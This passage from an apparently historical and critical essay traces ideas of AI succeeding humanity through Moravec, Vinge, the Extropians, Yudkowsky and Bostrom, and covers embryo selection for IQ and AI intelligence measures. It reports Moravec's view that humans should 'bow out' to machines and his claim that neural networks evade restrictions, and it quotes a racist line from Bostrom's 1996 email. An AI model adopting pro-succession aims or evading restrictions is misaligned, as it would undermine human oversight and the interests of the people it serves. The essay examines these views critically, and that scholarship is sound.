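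Moravec went further in his next book, *Robot* (1999). In his own summary of it, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", because every step towards them benefits their makers, sellers and users, and said that robots could displace people from existence rather quickly. This did not greatly alarm him, since he considered the machines "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and then "bow out". He therefore believed that people can build superintelligence, that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that this would be good.

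Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had become a prominent critic of his field, accused Moravec in a debate of talking about the genocide of biological humanity. According to Infobae, Moravec answered that no species lasts forever. That is true, but it doesn't answer the accusation, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't excuse murder. But Moravec did not propose killing anyone. He hoped that people could arrange a comfortable retirement by building "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while, though he thought the future belonged to the "wild" ones.

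### What the word "children" adds

Most parents accept that they will die before their children, and many hope their children will surpass them. Describing machines as humanity's children makes human extinction seem like one more change of generations, and makes anyone who resists it seem like a parent who refuses to let go. The comparison needs a good argument behind it, because most people would take the same forecast as a warning if the machines were described as rivals.

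Critics can object that human children are kin to their parents and usually share many of their interests. They need food, air and company, they inherit the emotions that make affection possible, and they normally love the people who raised them. A machine need not have any of this. When a human generation dies, humanity also continues in its children, but it would end if machines were the only heirs.

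The reply is that genes are not what matters most, since adopted children are heirs in every sense that most parents care about. Moravec pointed out that ordinary reproduction passes on genes in new combinations but loses much of what people value, because skills and memories die with their owners. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of AI, answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) with "Yes, but they will be our children". He observed that machine evolution can pass on acquired characteristics. A pianist's baby has to learn the piano from the beginning, whereas a machine could start with everything its predecessor had learned.

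Adoption supports the reply less well than it first appears to, because an adopted child has a human body and human feelings from the start, and these help the child acquire the family's values. Knowing a value is also different from being committed to it. A historian can understand Roman religion without worshipping Jupiter, and a machine could know all of human ethics without being moved by any of it. So whether culture makes machines our heirs in the sense that matters depends on how those machines turn out, and calling them our children doesn't settle it in advance.

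Neural networks have strengthened both sides of the dispute. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they inherit far more culture than the hand-built robots Moravec had in mind. But he told Kagan-Kans that such networks had already shown they could evade restrictions, and that people would have to make way for them. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), an account of the interview on a Chinese business site, he still regards replacement as a natural change of generations and not an evil, but accepts that it might end in an Oedipal conflict, a reference to the son who killed his father.

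The metaphor has also begun to affect how some people think about ordinary children. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Laura Spinney (2026) reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about biological reproduction. The host thought people would upload themselves instead, which would make their own survival a substitute for having children. Spinney's account relies on one guest's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is.

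### Minsky's questions about population

Minsky's essay has more in common with eugenics than Moravec's does. Minsky asked how many people should occupy the Earth and "What sorts of people should they be?" He wrote that parents conceive individuals by chance, and that someday people might be "composed" to a considered design. He also asked who should decide the attributes of these new minds, but did not answer. Galton, who had asked the same questions, thought men like himself should answer them.

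Galton feared that human ability was declining, whereas Minsky thought it had reached a plateau, since Einstein was not obviously a better scientist than Archimedes. Minsky blamed the slowness of the brain. He cited Thomas Landauer's review of memory experiments, which found that people retain no more than about two bits a second. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, this comes to some three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Because this limit applies to everyone, selecting the best parents would hardly help. Minsky proposed replacing the brain, part by part, with faster artificial components. He wrote that in doing so "we'll be making ourselves into machines", and saw little point in talking of "us" and "them".

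Minsky also tried his ideas on several audiences and polled them informally. He gave no exact numbers, but reported that at least three-quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough, while his scientist friends wanted centuries more. The majority's attitude worried him. He wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous, but did not consider that they might value different things.

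### Vinge and de Garis

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world in unpredictable ways. In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He based this on the steady improvement of computer hardware, for which he cited *Mind Children*, and on Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. He rejected Good's hope that such a machine would be docile, arguing that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

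Vinge listed four ways the Singularity might come about. Individual computers or large networks might become superhumanly intelligent, or people might become so through close connections to computers or biological improvement of the brain. He thus treated human enhancement and superior machines as alternative routes to the same event. He doubted that anyone could prevent it, because automation brings such advantages in business and war that a country which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. But he didn't welcome the result as Moravec did. He wrote that the physical extinction of the human race was one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening, and he hoped that enhancing people would be safer than building separate machines.

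Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who had tried to build artificial brains in Japan, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that a war over whether to build godlike machines would kill billions. "Cosmists" would want to build them, and "Terrans" would oppose them for fear that the machines would exterminate humanity. He counted himself a Cosmist, though he thought the Terrans' fear was reasonable and felt some guilt about his own work. Few others in this history thought the machines might kill everyone and still wanted to build them.

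### The Extropians

In 1988 the philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, launched a magazine called *Extropy*, and the Extropy Institute followed in 1992. They coined "extropy" as an opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. More's principles for the movement included boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for order that arises without a planner, as prices do in a market. Most early Extropians were libertarians and would have been appalled by a government that chose its citizens' spouses, as Galton had imagined.

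More also gave transhumanism its modern definition in a 1990 essay, writing that transhumanists seek to continue and accelerate "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form". For Julian Huxley, transhumanism had meant "man remaining man". More's definition drops that condition and refers to the advance of intelligent life rather than of humanity. A machine without human ancestors could carry on intelligent life in this sense, so a transhumanist could welcome AI succession without contradicting the definition. But the definition doesn't require transhumanists to welcome it, and More himself mainly wanted people to live longer and improve themselves.

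The institute's mailing list brought together many people who later shaped the debate about AI, including Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whose 1996 email about race and intelligence caused a scandal in 2023. Moravec spoke at the institute's first conference in 1994. These writers cited one another, met one another and reused one another's arguments, so the links between them are much firmer than those between Huxley and Moravec.

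Yudkowsky was seventeen when he wrote *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). He started from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years, and asked what would happen once AIs did the research. The first doubling would take them two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so by this calculation speed would become infinite within that time. The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought and that chip factories can keep pace, and neither is likely. Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible because 150,000 people were dying every day in the meantime.

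Yudkowsky later explained that he had expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what was truly right and then do it. On that premise, it hardly matters who builds the machine, and whatever it decides to do with humanity must be for the best. In the early 2000s he concluded that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded in 2000 to hasten superintelligence, began working on how to make it safe, and he became one of the best-known opponents of building it. He still thought superintelligence was possible and would be immensely powerful, but he had welcomed it only because he believed intelligence brought goodness.

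Intelligence testers had made a similar assumption. Lewis Terman wrote in 1916 that moral judgement, like business judgement, "is a function of intelligence", and used this to argue that the feeble-minded were a danger to society. The similarity does not show influence, because Socrates had also taught that people do wrong out of ignorance, and a seventeen-year-old could have reached the idea independently.

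### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought these ideas to a much larger audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Like Moravec, he extrapolated from the falling cost of computing. He predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. He expected people to merge with machines, at first through microscopic devices in the brain, until nearly all their thinking took place in the artificial part. Thomas notes that Kurzweil refuses the label "transhumanist" despite his great influence on the movement.

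Kurzweil held that the intelligent machines of the future would be human even if they were not biological, because they would grow out of human civilisation. On this view humanity would not be replaced, but only because Kurzweil widened the meaning of "human", much as Moravec did with "children". A person who declined to merge with machines would still live among beings who could outthink any unmodified human, and might reasonably ask whether people like her had been replaced.

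### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to give transhumanism more academic respectability and a broader politics than the Extropians had. Its Transhumanist Declaration asserted a moral right to use technology to extend one's mental and physical capacities, and advocated the well-being of "all sentience", whether in humans, animals, artificial intellects or possible extraterrestrials.

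Pearce wanted to abolish suffering in every creature capable of it, which would include any machine that could suffer, so the clause follows naturally from his aim. Jamie Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) lists transhumanism among the movements that fed into academic work on the moral standing of machines, along with animal ethics, environmental ethics and science fiction. But caring about a being's interests does not require wanting it to replace humans. Most people who think that cows matter do not want cows to replace us, and a declaration in favour of all sentient beings protects humans as well.

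Another clause leaves more room for succession. The Declaration warned that it would be tragic if "intelligent life" went extinct in a disaster involving advanced technology. A world of flourishing machines and no people would not be a tragedy by that wording. This is weak evidence that the drafters would have accepted such a world, because the clause appears in a warning about danger and they may only have wanted a phrase that covered uploaded minds and altered humans.

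### Eugenics without the state

By the late 1990s, parents could already test embryos for some genetic diseases, and philosophers were asking what else they might choose. The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar defended such choices, which he called "liberal eugenics", in an article of 1998 and a book of 2004. He wrote that the old eugenicists wanted to produce citizens from a single design, whereas under liberal eugenics the state stays neutral and parents follow their own values. He argued that genes and upbringing shape a child through the same process of development, so if it is acceptable for parents to give a child some benefit through diet or schooling, it is acceptable to give the same benefit through genes. But he held that parents must not narrow the range of lives open to the child.

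The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that genetic design differs from education. A teenager can question and reject her upbringing, but she cannot do the same with a genome that someone else designed, and so may not see herself as the author of her own life. Agar's supporters can answer that nobody chooses her genome anyway, and that a child cannot undo poor nutrition in infancy either. This answer is strong when the choice prevents a disease, since almost nobody would have wanted the disease, but weaker when parents design a child for a particular career.

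The association's Transhumanist FAQ, which Bostrom edited in 2003, rejected the word "eugenics", which Agar had accepted. It condemned the earlier movement's coercion, its assumptions about race and class, and the belief that selective breeding could achieve much in a useful time. But it defended parents' right to select and enhance their children, and said one could argue that they have a duty to do so once the methods are safe. Agar and the FAQ thus supported much the same practice and differed mainly over whether to call it eugenics.

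In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom traced the movement to Enlightenment humanism and discussed Haldane and Bernal as forerunners. He credited Julian Huxley with the word "transhumanism", but wrongly dated his use of it to 1927. He treated eugenics chiefly as one of the disasters of the twentieth century, a movement that Nazi crimes had discredited along with the idea of a centrally imposed better world. This understates the connection between eugenics and transhumanism, since Haldane, Muller and Huxley opposed the Nazis and still wanted to improve the human stock. But the essay does not prove that ideas passed from Haldane to the Extropians, because a movement can identify its forerunners long after it has formed.

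The sociologist James Hughes, who ran the association for several years, thought the absence of coercion was not enough. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued for a "democratic transhumanism", in which governments test enhancements for safety and make them available to everyone, so that the rich do not become a separate caste. He also wanted rights to depend on being a person, meaning a self-aware being, rather than on being human, which would protect enhanced people, great apes and thinking machines.

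Other critics doubted that private choice escapes the old hierarchies. The American sociologist Troy Duster warned in *Backdoor to Eugenics* (1990) that eugenics could return through screening and treatment, without any official plan. Parents choose in a society that already ranks people, and they want their children to do well in it. India, for example, banned prenatal testing for sex in 1994, but many families went on aborting female fetuses, and the 2001 census found only 927 girls under seven for every 1,000 boys. Thousands of separate decisions had reproduced the old preference for sons without any eugenicist ordering it.

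Thomas argues that the emphasis on individual choice helps transhumanists to avoid the question of who ranks whom, and makes individuals responsible if their choices turn out badly. He also observes that transhumanists have said much more about lifespan and intelligence than about well-being, which is harder to measure. Measurement also puts pressure on parents, because they can compare scores. IQ is relative, so if every child gained ten points, no child would move ahead. If only rich children gained them, the rest would fall behind. Defenders can fairly reply that greater ability has benefits beyond getting ahead of others, since a cleverer population might cure more diseases, and that Hughes's public provision would deal with unequal access. But it would not deal with prejudice, because everyone could then afford to select the traits that society already favours.

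Parents can now make such choices. Mother Jones (2026) describes New York subway advertisements that urge passengers to "Have your best baby" and direct them to the website PickYourBaby.com.

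## IQ and genetic selection in writing on superintelligence, 2002–2026

Nucleus Genomics, the company behind those advertisements, offers parents a prediction of each embryo's IQ. The superintelligence writers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had already calculated how many IQ points a couple's child might gain if the couple chose between embryos this way. They were interested in making people more intelligent. Other writers on AI turned to intelligence testing because they needed a definition of intelligence that would also fit machines.

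### Bostrom on "dysgenic pressures"

In 2002 Bostrom published a survey of existential risks, meaning events that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cripple its potential. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* points out that he listed "dysgenic pressures" among them. He reasoned that an advanced civilisation might depend on having enough talented people, and that in some places people who achieved more intellectually seemed to have fewer children. If this continued for long enough, he argued, humanity might evolve into a less intelligent but more fertile species.

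Galton had reached the same fear from the same premises in 1869, and the word "dysgenic" comes from the eugenics movement, so the two arguments do more than resemble each other. Bostrom included the fear in his list of possible disasters but, unlike the eugenicists, did not consider it urgent. He argued that IQ scores had risen over the past century, that parents would soon be able to give their children genetic advantages, and that human evolution is so slow that other developments would overtake it.

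### What choosing among embryos could achieve

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) considered couples who create several embryos through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and implant the one with the best genetic prospects for intelligence. Shulman worked on the paper as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

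The highest of ten values drawn at random from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Shulman and Bostrom put the standard deviation of genetic prospects for IQ among embryos of the same couple at 7.5 points, so choosing the best of ten gives an average gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their table, compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

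The standard deviation of 7.5 points follows from a heritability of 0.5. The variance of IQ is 15², or 225, so the genetic variance would be 112.5. About half of that, 56.25, is variation among children of the same parents, and its square root is 7.5.

A gain of 11.5 points also requires a laboratory to read an embryo's genetic prospects perfectly. In practice, laboratories use a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. If the score explains a share r² of the differences in IQ across the population, the average gain from ten embryos is

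gain = 1.54 × 15 × √(r² ÷ 2)

A score that explained 10 per cent of the differences would add about 5 points. If it instead explained 10 per cent of the genetic differences among the embryos themselves, the gain would be 3.6 points, which is 11.5 multiplied by the square root of 0.10.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, tested the idea on embryos simulated by combining the genomes of young Greek men whose cognitive ability had been measured. The genetic score they used explained 4.3 per cent of the differences in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points on average, and choosing from five, a more typical number for one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5.

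The outcome for any one child would remain very uncertain. Without selection, 95 per cent of people have IQs within 29.4 points of the average. By Karavani and colleagues' formula, selection would raise the expected IQ by 3 points but narrow the range only to about 28.8 points on either side of it. They also studied real families with as many as 20 grown children, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

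Companies have since claimed larger gains. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that Heliospect Genomics was offering to screen 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and claimed a gain of more than six IQ points. According to a reader's comment in the online magazine Aporia, a weak source, another firm, Herasight, has a calculator that shows a gain of about 7 points for the best of ten embryos. By the formula above, Herasight's score would have to explain about 18 per cent of the differences in IQ, four times as much as the score Karavani and colleagues tested. The essayist Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated that common genetic variants explain at least 33 per cent of the differences, which would allow a gain of up to 9 points.

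| Share of IQ differences explained | Average gain, best of ten embryos |
|---|---|
| 4.3% (score tested by Karavani and colleagues) | 3 points |
| 10% | 5 points |
| 18% (implied by the figure for Herasight) | 7 points |
| 33% (Gwern's estimate for common variants) | 9 points |
| 50% (assumed by Shulman and Bostrom) | 11.5 points |

These calculations may still overstate the gain. Researchers build polygenic scores by comparing unrelated people, and some variants predict high test scores partly because the people who carry them tend to grow up in richer or better-educated homes. Embryos of the same couple would share a home, so this part of the score can't help parents choose between them. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulates selection with a heritability of 0.14, an estimate from differences within families. If that is right, even a perfect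 score would gain only about 6 points from ten embryos, less than the figure for Herasight. Gwern would answer that such low estimates partly reflect poor tests, since he expects common variants to explain over 44 per cent of the differences in intelligence when researchers measure it better. A company's calculator cannot settle this dispute, which depends on data from siblings.

Advertising can also mislead even when its numbers are accurate. Several companies were already selling embryo selection for disease risks when Turley, Meyer and colleagues (2021) examined the practice in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Comparing an embryo from the top fifth of scores with one from the bottom fifth can make a score look powerful, but Turley and colleagues calculated that fewer than 3 per cent of couples would have exactly two viable embryos, one from each group. They argued that customers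 should look at the expected gain over an embryo picked at random. Professional societies have warned that polygenic screening is not ready for use in clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. *Foretelling the Future* notes that most of the data come from modelling, not from children born after selection.

Testing more embryos would not help much. By Shulman and Bostrom's method, choosing the best of 1,000 would raise IQ by only 24 points. They expected selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. They thought iterated embryo selection could have larger effects. Shulman first described this technique in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, combine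 these to make new embryos, and repeat. Ten generations might then take five years, and nobody in the intermediate generations would be born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds would raise IQ by less than 130 points.

Haldane's undergraduate had described a similar scheme in 1923, in which eggs came from a few chosen women and every generation made startling progress. Iterated selection would be faster because it doesn't wait for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom noted the drawback that parents would be less closely related to their children than usual. The method is still hypothetical, because nobody has produced a human baby from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells.

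### Raising human intelligence to keep up with AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated genetic selection as one of several possible paths to superintelligence, alongside AI, brain emulation and brain–computer interfaces. He thought selection could produce at least weak forms of superintelligence, but that machines had far greater potential. Some people who fear AI have since come to see human enhancement as a defence against it.

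In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2023) summarise Elon Musk's argument for brain implants: if AI keeps improving, it will make humans obsolete unless they radically enhance themselves by merging with it. They find it much less clear how an implant would provide that enhancement. Today's implants let paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm by thought, but a faster connection to a computer does not by itself make anyone better at judging its output.

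Yudkowsky wants an international ban on building superintelligence, and has suggested using the time a ban would provide to make some people intelligent enough to work out how to control it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, published an overview of methods for increasing intelligence in 2024. He considered brain implants and editing the genes of adults, but thought selecting or editing the genes of future children was the most promising. He helped found the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes this research.

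The plan is slow. A child conceived in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047, and many people in the field expect superintelligence well before then. The plan therefore makes sense only alongside a long pause in AI development, or for someone who expects superintelligence later. Adult gene editing or brain implants would avoid the wait if they worked, but no one has shown that either can raise a healthy adult's general intelligence.

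It is also unclear whether a more intelligent population would make the world safer. Shulman and Bostrom observed that human ability is a major input to scientific progress, which includes progress in AI. A generation with more brilliant scientists would have more people able to build superintelligence as well as more able to make it safe. As a gifted teenager, Yudkowsky wanted to hasten the Singularity. Supporters of enhancement can answer that he later changed his mind, and that better reasoning should on average help people notice a danger. But a company or government that fears losing a race may build a dangerous machine even if everyone involved understands the risk.

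The views of Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen make it harder to trace the belief in AI succession to eugenics. Their methods are closer to eugenics than those of most AI researchers, since they want to change the inherited intelligence of future people, but their aim is to keep humans from handing the world over to machines. Moravec, who welcomed machine successors, dismissed genetic improvement as a way of making second-rate robots.

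### The 1996 email and disputes about race

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that someone was searching the archives of the Extropians' mailing list, and he published an offensive email of his own before anyone else could. He had written it as a student in 1996, in a discussion about offensive ways of speaking. Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* quotes the email, in which Bostrom wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He then said that most people would take it to mean that he hated black people, and he used a racial slur to word that supposed meaning.

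In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and noted that he had apologised on the list within 24 hours. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability, and called this a moral travesty. He said he lacked the expertise to judge whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, and left the question to others. He said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favoured wide parental choice in genetic testing, including for some enhancements, a position close to what Agar called liberal eugenics.

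The Centre for Effective Altruism called the words of the email "recklessly flawed and reprehensible", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. Some academics found Bostrom's answers about eugenics evasive. EdCentral reported that Oxford University condemned the views in the email and opened an investigation. In August 2023 the investigators told Bostrom that they did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Oxford closed his Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, but the controversy over the email cannot have started their dispute, because the university had stopped the institute from hiring in 2020.

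In the 1996 email, Bostrom wrote that he believed there was a difference in intelligence between races. His 2023 apology rejected the email as a whole without saying whether he had changed his mind about average test scores or only regretted his language. Some effective altruists took this as a sign that he still held the old view. Others thought it unreasonable to expect him to deny any genetic influence when he had not studied the subject. The email is good evidence of what he was willing to write at 23, and it shows that people discussed race and IQ on the Extropians' list. His arguments about AI don't compare human groups, so the email is not evidence for or against them.

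Similar disputes have recurred among effective altruists and rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI. The philosopher David Thorstad has documented many of them on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, in a series on "human biodiversity", the phrase supporters use for the claim that races differ genetically in intelligence and behaviour. One of his cases is Manifest, a forecasting conference held at a rationalist venue in Berkeley in 2024. Its guests included several writers who had defended eugenics or claims of this kind. The organisers replied that they had invited these guests for other reasons, that these guests were a small minority of those invited, and that an invitation was not an endorsement.

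Another dispute concerned the British psychologist Richard Lynn's estimates of average IQ, which were below 70 for many African countries. In January 2025 Scott Alexander, one of the most widely read rationalist bloggers, argued that one could accept these figures without accepting a genetic explanation, because malnutrition, disease and poor schooling could be expected to lower scores. That inference is sound, but Lynn's figures are doubtful. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and put the average at about 82 by British standards. They also questioned whether the tests measured the same abilities in people who had little experience of such tests.

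Thorstad's cases show that some rationalist and effective altruist circles have tolerated, and sometimes welcomed, people who make claims about race that most specialists reject. The cases do not show how many members agree with these claims, because a conference guest list or a comment thread is a poor sample of a community. They also do not connect the claims to a belief in AI succession.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

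Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with ten definitions by psychologists, including Binet, Wechsler and the American Psychological Association's task force. They found common features in the definitions, such as an individual dealing with an environment, succeeding at some aim, and learning to cope with the unexpected. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned the sentence into a formula:

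Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. No environment can pay out more than 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
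- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. It halves with every additional bit.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could describe and that keeps to the limit on rewards.

Suppose a simple guessing game takes 5 bits to describe and chess takes 20. The guessing game then has a weight of 1/32, and chess about one in a million. An agent that earns 0.9 in the guessing game and nothing at chess scores 0.028 in total, while an agent that is perfect at chess and earns nothing in the guessing game scores about 0.000001. For this reason Legg and Hutter concluded that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had very low universal intelligence. A program that learned only simple patterns, but learned them in every environment, would score higher.

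The weighting also comes from intelligence testing. In a common test item, people must give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because it follows from a simpler rule. Legg and Hutter considered this preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, to be part of intelligence. They gave simple environments more weight so that agents with the same preference would do better on average.

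They rejected IQ, which is relative to a population, because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines keeps changing. Their measure does not depend on how other agents perform, so it avoids the problem that made Ashby's IQ of a million meaningless.

Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn it into a practical test that estimates the total from a sample of environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. If describing chess takes 10 more bits in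 one language than in another, chess gets 1,024 times less weight in the first. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of language can change the scores drastically, and concluded that this kind of intelligence is entirely subjective.

### Gottfredson's statement in papers on AI

Legg and Hutter also discussed a definition from a statement that 52 experts had signed, and found it compatible with their own. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. In March 2023 a team at Microsoft used the same definition in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a widely read paper on an early version of GPT-4.

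The American psychologist Linda Gottfredson had drafted the statement for the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book on IQ and social class. *Linda Gottfredson* (Bjarnason 2023) drew attention to her role by linking to her profile at the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups. The statement puts the average IQ of black Americans at about 85. It says there is no definitive answer to why groups differ, and that most experts think environment matters but genes could be involved too. Gottfredson had also received grants from the Pioneer Fund, whose first president, Harry Laughlin, wrote the model sterilisation law that the Nazi statute resembled.

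The old eugenics movement is connected through people and money to a statement that AI researchers cited. This connection is a better reason to doubt the statement's authority than to doubt its definition of intelligence. One can agree that intelligence includes reasoning and planning without accepting anything the statement says about race, and Binet or Wechsler could have supplied a similar definition. Legg and Hutter called the statement "fairly mainstream" because so many experts had signed it, but Gottfredson had invited 131 experts, and 48 of them replied that they would not sign. Only some of those 48 disagreed with its contents.

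### Human test categories applied to machines

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, made much heavier use of intelligence testing. They defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which places *g* above a set of broad abilities and many narrow ones. One of the authors, Kevin McGrew, had helped to develop the theory. They chose ten areas and gave each a weight of 10 per cent:

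- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

Raymond Cattell, the first person the theory is named after, was a British-American psychologist and a lifelong eugenicist. In *The Fight for Our National Intelligence* (1937), he predicted that average IQ in Britain would fall by about a point a decade because less intelligent people had more children. When he tested children in Leicester again thirteen years later, the average had risen slightly. He later devised a scientific religion called Beyondism, in which groups would compete so that evolution could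 continue, and failing cultures would be phased out through education and birth control. In 1997 the American Psychological Foundation postponed a lifetime achievement award to him after critics objected to these writings. Cattell replied that he abhorred racism and now supported only voluntary eugenics, and he withdrew his name from consideration.

The link from Cattell to Hendrycks and colleagues is documented, but they use his classification of mental abilities and not his eugenic programme. Cattell and his student John Horn developed the distinction between fluid intelligence, which people use on new problems, and crystallised intelligence, which they build up through learning. John Carroll confirmed much of it in 1993 by reanalysing more than 400 sets of test results, and anyone can check that evidence without holding a view on eugenics.

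It is less clear whether the categories suit machines. *g* and the broad abilities describe how people differ from one another, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that it remains open whether a test item measures the same property in a machine. Remembering a long list of digits is informative about people because they find it hard, but it is trivial for a computer. Choosing the areas and weighting them equally also involve judgement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from McGrew's earlier work. These include smell, touch and movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out because they wanted to measure only the mind. If mathematics counted for 15 per cent and storing memories for 5, GPT-5 would score 62 instead of 57.

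Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose in seven of the ten areas and fell in none. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found in 2024 that language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, much as Spearman had found with schoolboys. This could be because developers usually train larger models on more data of every kind, which would raise all the scores together, rather than because the models share a single mental power. In *Defining intelligence* (2024), Gignac and Szodorai argued that an intelligent system must be able to reach goals that are new to it, and that much of what AI systems show is closer to achievement or expertise, since they may have practised similar problems in training.

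### An AI with an IQ of 6,455

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. It might have as much general intelligence as an ordinary adult, or it might only be very good at the puzzles in intelligence tests. He proposed asking instead whether a machine excelled at particular tasks that could make it dangerous whatever its IQ, including strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and improving its own intelligence.

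His definition of superintelligence also refers to performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Erler and Müller remark that people typically explain the idea by starting from general human intelligence and imagining "more of the same". That picture makes superintelligence easy to grasp, but the arguments that machines could take over depend only on the claim that machines will outperform people at enough of the tasks that confer power. Evidence from those tasks can support or refute that claim.

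Embryo selection needs IQ or a very similar measure, because a laboratory must rank embryos by a single number. It also needs the measured trait to be heritable, but heritability has no bearing on whether a machine can write better software. The plan to breed or engineer people who can control AI depends on both the measure and its heritability. It also assumes that test scores would correlate with the rare abilities the work requires.

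The claim that a more intelligent being has a better right to the future depends on a single ranking of minds. If one being is better at mathematics and another at understanding what others feel, someone has to decide how much each ability counts before calling either more intelligent. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, warn against presuming that goals like AGI are free of values. Even an agreed ranking would not show that the being at the top deserves more. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, counts reward of any kind, so a machine could earn a very high score in environments that reward cruelty.

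## Arguments that AI succession is inevitable, 2022–2026

Between 2022 and 2026, several writers argued on different grounds that AI succession was likely or certain. Some of them wanted people to prevent it, as Butler had. The claim that succession is inevitable is the hardest version to defend, because it requires showing that machines will take over even if people try to stop them.

### Sutton's four premises

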